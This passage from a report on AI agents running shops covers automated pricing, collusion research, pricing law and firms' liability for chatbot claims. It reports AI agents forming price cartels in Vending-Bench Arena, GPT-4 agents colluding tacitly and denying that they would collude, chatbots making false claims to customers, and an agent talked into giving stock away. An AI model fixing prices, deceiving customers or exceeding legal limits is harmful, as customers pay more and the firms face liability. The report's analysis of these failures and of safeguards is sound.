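Fable's results also show that the simulation may reveal little about sales. The model that came twelfth on Vending-Bench made 11 of the 12 real sales. However, three days in the holiday season are too short to judge a new business, and most human founders wouldn't be profitable by then either.

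### Which decisions improved

These experiments are weak evidence about whether agents can run a business profitably. The shops are few and small, their customers are often journalists or AI researchers, and nobody ran a matching shop with a human manager. A café with ten customers a day would probably lose money under a human manager too. The organisers also benefit from publicity, since Anthropic sells the model behind Claudius and Luna, and Andon Labs offers a platform for autonomous companies.

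The experiments are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes agents make, because ordering 3,000 gloves would be a mistake at any café. They can't show how common such mistakes are, because the strangest ones get the most publicity.

Many of the detailed examples also come from old models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025) and Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) are about 21 and 14 months older than Fable 5.2. Mona was running on a Gemini model from spring 2026 or earlier when it opened the café. The newest models have been tested only in the three-day trial, which was too short for an agent to forget an order from last month or for customers to learn how to manipulate it.

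| Kind of decision | What improved | What still went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing and ordering by a set procedure | Claudius largely stopped selling at a loss | Mona ordered bread too late or bought too much |
| Discounts, refunds and favours | Claudius gave fewer discounts | Its manager granted most lenient requests, and reporters got the stock for free |
| Keeping track of orders and rules | Agents got tools for notes and reminders | Mona, Vendo and Luna all lost track of something important |
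| Noticing that a law applies | No clear improvement | Agents offered an illegal wage and a banned contract |

Each weakness needs a different safeguard. For ordering, the firm can show the agent costs, stock levels and past orders, and limit quantities, so a person doesn't need to approve every order.

Favours are harder, because each one can look reasonable and the customer is often pleasant. Software can enforce a limit, but the limit has to cover discounts, refunds, credits and gifts together, since Seymour Cash replaced one kind of favour with another. Requests above the limit should go to a person who hasn't taken part in the conversation.

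Since the shop can't list every obscure law in advance, it can have a person approve every type of commitment it rarely makes, such as hiring someone or fixing a price months ahead. Better memory wouldn't have stopped the onion contract, but this rule would have sent it to somebody with a reason to look up the law, so the shop wouldn't have depended on a colleague who happened to know it.

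## Prices set by software without a person

Sellers let software set their prices long before AI agents ran whole shops. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. Pricing therefore offers more years of evidence than most commercial decisions about what happens when no person approves each one.

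### How a repricer works

A repricer needs data, a rule for turning the data into a price, limits on that price, and a time between updates. A kitchenware shop might have its repricer charge one cent less than the cheapest rival with kettles in stock, stay between $24 and $34, and check every 15 minutes. If the cheapest rival charges $27.50, the shop charges $27.49. If that rival drops to $22, the shop charges its minimum of $24. If the only rival left charges $39.99, the shop charges its maximum of $34.

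With 10,000 products, the shop makes 960,000 pricing decisions a day. Most leave the price unchanged, but the rest are still far too many for an employee to approve.

More advanced repricers learn their own pricing rules. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) describes software that starts from past prices, sales and costs, tries new prices, and repeats the successful ones more often. Vendors say a large majority of their customers let the software run without human intervention.

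A language-model agent works from a written instruction, such as "maximise profit in the long run". It needs no training on the shop's own data, and it can use information that a fixed rule ignores, such as a news report about a product recall. But nobody can look up its pricing rule in the code, and each decision costs more than one made by an ordinary repricer. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) therefore also studies a cheaper arrangement, in which the model periodically writes a pricing plan and ordinary software draws prices from it. The paper mentions commercial designs in which an agent prepares price changes for an employee to approve.

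Firms have begun to use such tools. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) names Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, as examples.

### The penny prices of December 2014

From about 7 to 8 p.m. on December 12, 2014, a fault in the repricing software RepricerExpress cut the prices of other firms' goods on Amazon's British site to as little as a penny. According to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014), the vendor had advertised its service as "risk free and safe in every way".

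Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch* (2014) attributes the glitch to a self-reinforcing loop and reports that some sellers lost up to $30,000. The owner of Go2Games, a video games retailer, told Channel 4 News that £10,990.78 worth of its goods had already shipped. Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* (2014) cites an estimate of 2,000 affected sellers, but that figure and the 75 million in the title both come from Feedvisor, a competing vendor.

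Restoring the prices took a few more hours. RepricerExpress said Amazon had cancelled the vast majority of the orders and would not penalise the sellers (Bold, 2014). Disappointed customers still left bad feedback. EcommerceBytes quotes a seller who said that, because of this feedback, some sellers had already lost the Buy Box, the prominent position Amazon gives to one seller's offer. Checking prices afterwards also requires someone to be available. Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company* describes a firm that was holding its Christmas party when the prices fell.

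Two shops can create a loop of this kind. Suppose shops A and B both sell the kettle for $29.99, and each sets its repricer to charge 10 percent less than the other. A cuts its price to $26.99, B to $24.29, A to $21.86, and so on. After 76 cuts, the price is about a penny.

If A has a floor of $24, its third price is $24 instead of $21.86. B then drops to $21.60 and stays there because A's price has stopped moving, so one shop's floor stops the loop for both. Without the floor, A would lose $1,419 if it sold 100 kettles for a penny each. At $24, it would earn $980 on the same 100 kettles, before fees.

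The price floor has to work even when the repricer fails. If the repricer both stores and applies the floor, one fault can break both the pricing and the floor, so the shop's own system or the marketplace should separately reject prices below it. The shop also has to keep the floor in line with current costs and charges. A floor of $24 doesn't protect the shop after the supplier raises the kettle's cost to $25, or if the shop counted on a $5 postage charge that the marketplace has stopped adding.

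A price floor limits the loss on each product but doesn't reveal the fault. If the prices of 2,000 products fall to their floors within an hour, every price is still inside its band, and the shop may lose most of its usual profit for the weekend. An alarm on the number of products at their floor price would catch this.

### How prices can rise without an agreement

Automated pricing can also harm customers by keeping prices high. Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to. Each seller avoids cutting its price because it expects the others to respond.

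Suppose shops A and B both sell the same kettle for $34, and each sells ten a day for a profit of $198. If A cuts its price to $29.99, it sells 18 a day and makes $284, an extra $86. Once B matches the cut, each shop sells 11 a day and makes $174, which is $24 less than before. If B checks prices once a week, A gains about $600 before B reacts. If B uses software that matches the cut within an hour, A gains less than $4 and then loses $24 a day while the low price lasts. A therefore makes more by keeping its price at $34, and customers pay $4 more per kettle than if both shops had cut their prices.

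Under the strategy, if one seller undercuts, the other punishes it with low prices, and both later return to the high price. Clark and Ershov point out that faster reactions make undercutting less profitable, so high prices are easier to sustain.

As with other pricing patterns, an employee who approves price changes one at a time wouldn't notice anything wrong, because matching a competitor's price cut looks like competition and going back to $34 after the competitor has done so looks sensible.

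### What simple learning algorithms did

Calvano and colleagues tested whether algorithms could discover this strategy by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a method in which the software keeps a table of how much each possible price is likely to earn, now and later, given the prices in the last round. With two sellers and 15 possible prices, the table has 15 × 15 × 15, or 3,375, entries. After each round, the software updates one of them:

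**new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (this round's profit + δ × best estimate for the next round)**

Here α is the weight given to new experience, and δ is the weight given to future profit (0.95 in the main tests). The software picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the best estimate. The two sellers couldn't communicate and started with no information about the market.

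The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured profits on a scale from the competitive level (0 percent) to what a monopolist would earn (100 percent). The averages ranged from 70 to 90 percent. When one seller undercut, the other punished it for a limited time, and prices then gradually returned to their earlier level.

High prices alone could have meant the software had learned badly, so the researchers removed the conditions that make punishment work. When they lowered δ to 0.35, so that future losses mattered little, the gain fell from over 80 percent to 16 percent. The gain was also small when the software couldn't remember past prices.

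With settings in the middle of the range, the sellers took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle on a strategy. At one round every 15 minutes, that would take about 24 years, and each firm would lose money during that time by trying random prices. Calvano and colleagues say prices began to rise much earlier, but they call the time scale an open issue.

### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations have to publish their prices and pricing software that learns became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to stations' margins, the difference between the price and the cost of the fuel.

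No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in pricing. They looked at how often a station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to crude oil prices and local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed sharply within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

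Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins, such as having a better manager. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted whether a station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had, since headquarters probably influenced the decision. According to Clark and Ershov's summary, they estimated with this method that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent.

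The increase appeared only at stations with local competitors. Better demand forecasts alone would not explain this, because they should have helped stations without competitors too. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only where all of them had adopted the software, by almost 40 percent. Adopters in these areas also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase.

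The percentages refer to margins, so the prices drivers pay rise by a smaller percentage. A station earning 8 cents a litre would earn about 11 cents after a 40 percent increase. The estimates also depend on the method. An earlier draft by Assad put the increases at 9 percent for stations with competitors and 28 percent for pairs of stations that had both adopted the software. The study can't show whether neighbouring stations used the same vendor, and Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any brand or software company broke the law.

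### Language models need no training

Fish and colleagues repeated the two-seller experiment with language models, which don't need to spend years learning. In each of 300 rounds, each GPT-4 agent received its own sales and profits, both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit, without suggesting that they cooperate with their competitor. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

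The researchers ran 21 sessions with each of two versions of the instruction. In one, they told the agent not to undermine profitability. In the other, they told it that charging less than the competitor usually increases sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the one about profitability led to higher prices and nearly monopoly profits. A shop owner could easily write either instruction without thinking about competition law.

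The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, the researchers went back to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about either avoiding a price war or undercutting. On average, the agent charged more after the first and less after the second.

In February 2026, the researchers repeated the test with the instruction about profitability and a newer model, GPT-5.2. For a product that costs the seller $10, the competitive price in this market would be $14.70 and the monopoly price $19.20. The agents charged $17.90 on average.

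Two seemingly sensible precautions failed with GPT-4. Prices stayed about the same when the agents were told that early profit was better than late profit, even though this should have made price cuts more attractive. Asking the model whether it would collude didn't reveal the problem, because its answer was no.

### How realistic the experiments are

Real competitors rarely use identical agents in an unchanging market with two sellers. Keppo, Li and colleagues varied these conditions in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), using agents built mainly on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Patient agents had instructions to maximise long-term profit, while short-sighted ones prioritised immediate profit.

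| Competing sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| A patient and a short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A shop with many competitors therefore has less reason to worry than one of only three selling a particular spare part. Using a different size of model made almost no difference, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices.

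How a firm connects the model to its data also affects prices. Bichler and colleagues had agents sell identical products, a market where theory predicts prices close to cost. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that saw a summary of their own profits and wrote a pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards the competitive price.

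Older kinds of software also produced lower prices in this market. The researchers tested all 28 pairings of seven standard learning algorithms, excluding Q-learning, and 25 ended near the competitive price after ten million rounds. Automation therefore does not always lead to high prices.

Sellers also have reasons to undercut high prices. When Fish and colleagues had an agent with the profitability instruction compete against one with the undercutting instruction, both charged more than the competitive price, but the one that undercut earned more. A shop that learned this might switch to the undercutting instruction, which would benefit customers.

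The petrol study partly addresses the objection about realism, since its stations had real customers and changing costs, and some still raised their margins. But the software was older, and everyone in that market can see everyone else's prices. No comparable field study of language models exists yet, so it is unclear how much they have raised prices outside the laboratory.

### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

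Agents can also agree on prices openly if they can communicate. In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Andon Labs' simulation, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and then wrote that its "pricing coordination worked".

Later models differed in how often they colluded on prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In separate simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which explains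 only part of the difference.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in a simulated vending business. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 truces. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later proposed dividing up products or setting minimum prices.

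These cartels were unstable, but a real firm could be in legal trouble as soon as its agent proposed one. Firms can prevent such proposals more easily than tacit collusion. A pricing agent doesn't need an email account, and software can hold any message to a competitor until an employee has read it. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, the agents exchanged no messages, so these safeguards would not have prevented the collusion.

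### Whether clicking "accept" protects a firm

The RealPage case tests whether a firm can avoid these problems by having software recommend prices and an employee accept them. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department and several states sued it in 2024. According to Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*, the complaint alleged that RealPage used confidential information from competing landlords in its recommendations and discouraged landlords from setting rents independently.

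Landlords could formally refuse any recommendation, but the software had a feature that accepted recommended rents automatically. According to the government, other features limited price decreases or brought competing users' prices into line. An employee who reviewed every recommendation could judge whether, for example, $2,150 was reasonable for a two-bedroom flat in that building, but the figure would still have been calculated using competitors' confidential data.

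The Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025, which required a judge's approval. Most of its terms concern data and the design of the software:

- RealPage has to stop using competitors' confidential data when it calculates current rents. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States*.
- Its models may not identify geographic effects in areas smaller than a state, and it has to remove or redesign the features that limited price decreases or aligned competitors' prices. REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software* adds that it has to stop surveying landlords for sensitive information and accept a court-appointed monitor.
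- It has to remove automatic acceptance of rents unless a customer manually turns it on, as CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software* reports.

Landlords may therefore still let the software set rents without anyone's approval, but they have to choose that option. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It says its use of pooled data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies (National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025)). A critic in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* argues the deal "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing". The settlement left lawsuits by state attorneys general and a class action in Tennessee unresolved, so it doesn't establish what the law requires of landlords who approved each rent.

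California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, also covers pricing software that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data. A firm may not use such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and nobody may coerce a firm into adopting the price the software recommends. The law doesn't require a person to approve prices.

Human approval is therefore a weak defence if the data are the problem, and the law generally doesn't require it. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that a firm that adopts pricing software without any agreement with other firms wouldn't break competition law in most countries, even if prices rose as a result. But Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," so a firm should understand the software it has bought.

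### Prices that differ by customer

Software can also charge different customers different prices for the same product at the same time. An approver who sees one price at a time won't notice this either. In late 2025, Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers check the prices of the same groceries on the delivery service Instacart. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest price for a product was up to 23 percent above the lowest. Instacart said the differences came from random tests, not personal data, and ended the tests that December.

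Lawmakers have focused on prices based on personal data, often called surveillance pricing. In 2022, Target settled a California lawsuit for $5 million over its app showing different prices in the car park and in the shop. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, describes a television whose price in the app changed by $100 between the two places.

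New York State began by requiring disclosure. Since November 2025, most businesses there that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price have had to say so next to the price. Several states and cities have since gone further. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) describes the situation in mid-November 2026.

| Place | Bans on surveillance pricing |
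|---|---|
| New Jersey | Signed in July 2026 |
| Connecticut and Maryland | Already law |
| Seattle | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York City | Passed by the City Council on November 12, 2026 |
| New York State | Passed by the legislature in June 2026, still waiting for the governor's signature in mid-November |

New Jersey's ban on surveillance pricing applies to groceries and covers data from cameras and sensors in shops as well as data collected online (MediaPost, *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries*, 2026). The state also stopped shops from installing new electronic shelf labels for a year (PYMNTS, *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels*, 2026). New York City's bill allows fines of up to $1,000 per violation but exempts genuine, transparent discounts, such as loyalty programmes and student prices.

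Smalley notes that public evidence of how many companies use personal data this way is limited. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered nine companies to explain their practices.

An agent could begin personalised pricing without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a shop gives its agent access to customer records to answer questions about orders, and also lets it offer discounts to increase profit. The agent may learn to offer 15 percent off to people who have twice left a kettle in their basket, and nothing to regular customers, who would buy it anyway. Regular customers then pay more because of what the shop knows about them. The shop can prevent this by keeping customer records out of the pricing system and applying discounts only under published rules.

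### Which pricing decisions need a person

An agent or repricer can make routine price changes on its own within a set price range, as long as separate software enforces the range and somebody monitors the results. These changes are too frequent for a person to approve each one, and an approver would miss the most serious problems anyway. Decisions that shape thousands of later prices do need human approval.

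Fish and colleagues show that a single sentence in a pricing agent's instructions can change prices substantially, so a change to the agent's objective deserves more attention than a change to any single product's price. Before using a new instruction, a firm can test it in a simulated market by having a simulated competitor cut its price. The firm can then see whether the agent competes, or punishes the cut and then leads prices back up. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities run similar tests.

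A person also has to approve every data source. Public prices, the shop's own sales and a supplier's costs are usually acceptable, but the shop needs legal advice before using data from competitors' private records or from individual customers. These decisions are rare and specific, and the approver can check them against a contract or a list of database permissions, so they meet most of the conditions for effective approval. The approver should also ask whether competitors use the same software and whether it pools their data.

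The band needs regular review. Suppose the kettle's average price rises from $28 to $33 over six months, although cost and demand haven't changed. Every price was within the $24 to $34 band, so only a comparison over time reveals the increase. The reviewer may not want to stop it, because the shop is making more money. Such reviews therefore protect the firm from legal risk better than they protect its customers, who depend on competition authorities to watch prices across the whole market.

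Emergencies require a person's judgment because a price band chosen for ordinary weeks may be wrong or even illegal. If a flood contaminates a town's water, a repricer will raise the price of bottled water as sales speed up. California, for example, generally forbids sellers from raising the price of emergency supplies by more than 10 percent after an emergency declaration. A case of water that cost $20 the day before could cost no more than $22, even if the shop's usual ceiling was $28. Software should freeze the prices of such goods as soon as the authorities declare an emergency, without waiting for approval, and only a person should be able to lift the freeze.

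## Who answers for an agent's claims, promises and contracts

When an agent sets a wrong price or makes a false claim, the customer can't sue the agent. In the cases decided so far, courts have usually made the firm that used the agent to deal with customers pay. An employee's approval can prevent a mistake and sometimes helps the firm show that it took care, but it rarely changes who is responsible.

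### Promises from a chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the correct rule.

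In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's misleading answer as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another.

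Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The tribunal made two slips in its addition, without which the damages would have been C$670.88.)

The principle is older than language models. Sookman (2024) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. In one of those cases, a US court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had renewed.

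Negligence depends on how much care a firm took, so human review could in theory have helped Air Canada. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. A firm that could show its staff had tested the chatbot on common questions and corrected its errors would have a better argument, though it might still lose.

A German court reached a similar result in May 2026 under a rule that doesn't require carelessness. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, had a chatbot on its website. Someone asked it whether the company's two managing directors, doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes and offered an appointment. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training, and two of the three specialist titles the chatbot gave them don't exist.

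The judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW won and published, rejects several versions of "the software did it":

- Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no person had decided on its answers. The court held that this made no difference, because the company had chosen to use the chatbot and could control what it did. After the complaint, the company had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist".
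- A contractor had built the chatbot, reportedly using only the company's own accurate texts. The company was still responsible for the contractor's work.
- The company argued that people know AI makes mistakes. The court found no evidence for this and thought that many customers trust a computer's answer more than a person's.

The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even if liability had required carelessness, because the company should have expected customers to ask about its doctors' qualifications and made sure before launch that the chatbot answered correctly. It ordered the company to pay €260 in costs and to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the decision was not final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's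 Federal Court of Justice.

A Munich court also ruled against Google in 2026 over its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Heaton (2026) explains in *You can't blame the AI* that the summaries had linked two publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did. Google argued that users could check those sources, but the court treated the summaries as "the defendant's own statements". A shop whose agent writes comparisons with competitors' products could face a similar claim.

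DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar US ruling as of June 2026. It suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability (liability without fault) for what chatbots state on firms' own websites. That is a plausible reading of the German case, but the Canadian tribunal required carelessness, and small-claims decisions don't bind other courts.

In the United States, a customer might also rely on apparent authority, the rule that a firm is bound if its own conduct leads a reasonable person to believe someone can act for it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that a chatbot with the firm's branding and a customer-service role meets this test. An internal rule requiring a manager to approve refunds above $100 wouldn't help the firm if customers didn't know about it.

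A firm's liability is also limited by whether the user could reasonably rely on what the agent said. In December 2023, a user told a California car dealer's chatbot to agree with everything, then got it to accept $1 for a Chevrolet Tahoe. The user could hardly claim to have believed the dealer meant it. The Hamm court left open whether a firm is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with leading questions, as the reporters did when they talked Anthropic's shop agent into giving away its stock.

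### Contracts that nobody read

An agent that buys stock or accepts orders can commit a firm to a contract without anyone at the firm knowing. US law settled this long before language models, in the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that every state except New York has adopted. Section 14, as printed in the Minnesota Legislature's *Automated Transactions* (2000), allows two firms' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or agreed. It also covers contracts between an electronic agent and a person.

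Suppose a kitchenware shop's agent accepts a supplier's offer of 5,000 kettles. The shop can't escape the contract just because no employee saw the order. If the agent had needed an employee's approval before accepting, there would have been no contract until the employee approved. A veto period that starts after the agent accepts doesn't protect the shop in this way unless the supplier has agreed to let the shop cancel during that period.

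A shop can use the same idea when it sells. Under many online shops' terms, a customer's order is only an offer, which the shop accepts when it ships the goods, so it can cancel a mispriced order before then. Amazon's British site has such terms, which may explain how it could cancel most of the penny orders in 2014. If a shop lets its agent automatically confirm and ship orders, it loses this chance to catch a mistake.

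Section 10 of the model law has a rule for errors that protects people but not the firms that use agents. If a customer types 11 kettles instead of one, and the shop's software gives no chance to prevent or correct the error, the customer can cancel, provided they notify the shop promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and have not used or benefited from them. The customer would not have this right if the shop had shown them a screen with "11 kettles, $329.89" and asked them to approve the order.

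A shop whose own agent makes the mistake has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper's error led a car dealer to advertise a used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995. California's Supreme Court let the dealer out of the contract, even though nobody at the dealership had checked a proof of the advertisement. But the dealer had to take a dispute about a $12,000 mistake all the way to that court to win.

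Whether a sale is binding can also depend on what the buyer knew. In Singapore's *Digilandmall* case, an employee accidentally listed laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66 in 2003, and six buyers ordered 1,606 of them. The courts found that the buyers knew about the mistake and refused to enforce the sales. By the same reasoning, someone who orders 500 kettles at $2.69 has a weaker claim than someone who orders one and may have thought the price was a promotion.

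It is harder to say what a buyer knew when the buyer is a program, as in the Singapore Court of Appeal case *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). B2C2 traded automatically on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault cut Quoine's software off from outside market prices, leaving few orders on the exchange. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price for such situations of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software then bought ether at that price for customers whose positions it was closing. B2C2 received more than 3,000 bitcoin for about 309 ether, which was worth roughly 12 bitcoin.

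Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its own terms made completed orders irreversible. Four of the five judges held it liable for the reversal, as Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports. Because B2C2's software always followed fixed rules, the court looked at what its programmer knew. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, Quoine had to show that the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept such an offer, and that he acted to exploit that. The court considered the programmer's knowledge from the writing of the program until the trade.

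Quoine couldn't show this. Asia Law Network adds that the court thought the buyers were mistaken about how the platform worked, not about the contract's terms, and expected Quoine's programmer to have set limits that would block such trades. The dissenting judge, Lord Mance, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the prices, and would have allowed the reversal.

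The majority's approach is harder to apply to a language model, because its developer can't predict every offer it will make. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when such a system makes a contract on its own, a question *Quoine* doesn't answer.

Human approval can hurt a firm whose agent buys at a mistaken price. If a shop's agent finds $400 mixers for $4 and orders 50, the supplier may struggle to prove that anyone at the shop knew about the mistake. But if a buyer at the shop saw the price and approved the order, the supplier can ask what that buyer knew. A price floor in separate software protects the supplier better than any argument about what the shop knew.

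### Evidence for product claims

Advertising law requires an advertiser to have evidence for a claim, but it doesn't require a person to approve it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it (substantiation). An advertiser can't defend an unsubstantiated claim by showing that it believed the claim, that an agent wrote it, or that the claim later turned out to be true.

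New factual claims are poorly suited to review after action, because the seller has already broken the rule by the time an employee looks for the evidence. Approval before action works only if the approver checks the evidence and not just the style of the text. A shop can also comply without a person approving each listing, by limiting its agent to a list of claims that an expert has already matched to products and test reports.

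The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells firms that they are responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company supplies it. Knights' *CMA publishes guidance on the use of agentic AI* explains that if an agent's error breaches a contract with a customer, the claim is against the business, because UK law doesn't treat the AI as a party to the contract.

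The guidance recommends having a person "in the loop", but its examples mostly describe regular checks. Someone with appropriate experience should review AI-generated marketing, refund decisions and answers to customers, and the firm should quickly correct any instructions that cause problems. A shop could meet most of this by reviewing a good sample of the agent's work and having a fast way to stop it. The guidance emphasises public statements and warns that a firm that is slow to fix a problem may break the law.

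Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to impose fines and order compensation without first going to court, according to Pinsent Masons. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* gives the maximum fine as 10 percent of worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher. The fixed sum, which most coverage leaves out, matters more to a small shop. A shop with a turnover of £500,000 could be fined up to 60 percent of it.

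### "Eco-friendly" and "supports immunity" on 2,000 listings

Suppose a shop sells 1,940 pieces of kitchenware and 60 teas and vitamin drinks. It tells its agent to make the listings more appealing, and the agent adds "eco-friendly" and "supports immunity" to all 2,000. The two phrases fall under different rules, and those rules vary by market.

| Phrase | Market | Rule | What a reviewer needs to see |
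|---|---|---|---|
| Eco-friendly | United States | FTC guidance advises against general environmental claims without a stated, specific benefit | Proof of a specific benefit that the listing can name instead |
| Eco-friendly | EU | General green claims are banned unless the seller can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance | An EU Ecolabel licence or equivalent proof for that exact product |
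| Eco-friendly | UK | The claim must not mislead, and the seller needs evidence for it | Evidence on the product's whole life, from materials to disposal |
| Supports immunity | United States | The seller needs competent and reliable scientific evidence | Human studies of the same ingredient at the same dose |
| Supports immunity | EU and Great Britain | Health claims for foods need official authorisation | The authorised wording, and a laboratory report showing enough of the nutrient |

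EU Directive 2024/825, which has applied since September 27, 2026, adds general green claims such as "eco-friendly", "green" and "energy efficient" to the list of practices that are always unfair. A regulator therefore doesn't have to show that the claim misled anyone. The directive also bans claims about a whole product that are true of only one part, such as "made with recycled material" when only the packaging is recycled, and claims that a product is climate-neutral because the seller has bought carbon offsets.

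A claim is no longer general if the listing clearly specifies it in the same place. "All the energy used to make this packaging comes from renewable sources" is specific, although the seller must still be able to prove it. The shop should replace "energy-saving" in the kettle's listing with a measured result, such as "uses 15 percent less electricity per litre than our previous model", and keep the test report.

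Whether the immunity claim is allowed depends on the ingredients. In the EU, a seller may state that vitamin C "contributes to the normal function of the immune system" if the food contains enough of it. A drink generally needs at least 6 milligrams per 100 millilitres, so a reviewer needs the laboratory report to check the claim. "Supports immunity" isn't the authorised wording, so the shop should use the official text.

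In the United States, the phrase is a claim about how the body works. Sellers of dietary supplements can make such claims without advance approval if they have evidence, but the manufacturer must also notify the Food and Drug Administration and print a disclaimer on the label. "Prevents colds" would be a claim about a disease, which the law generally allows only for drugs.

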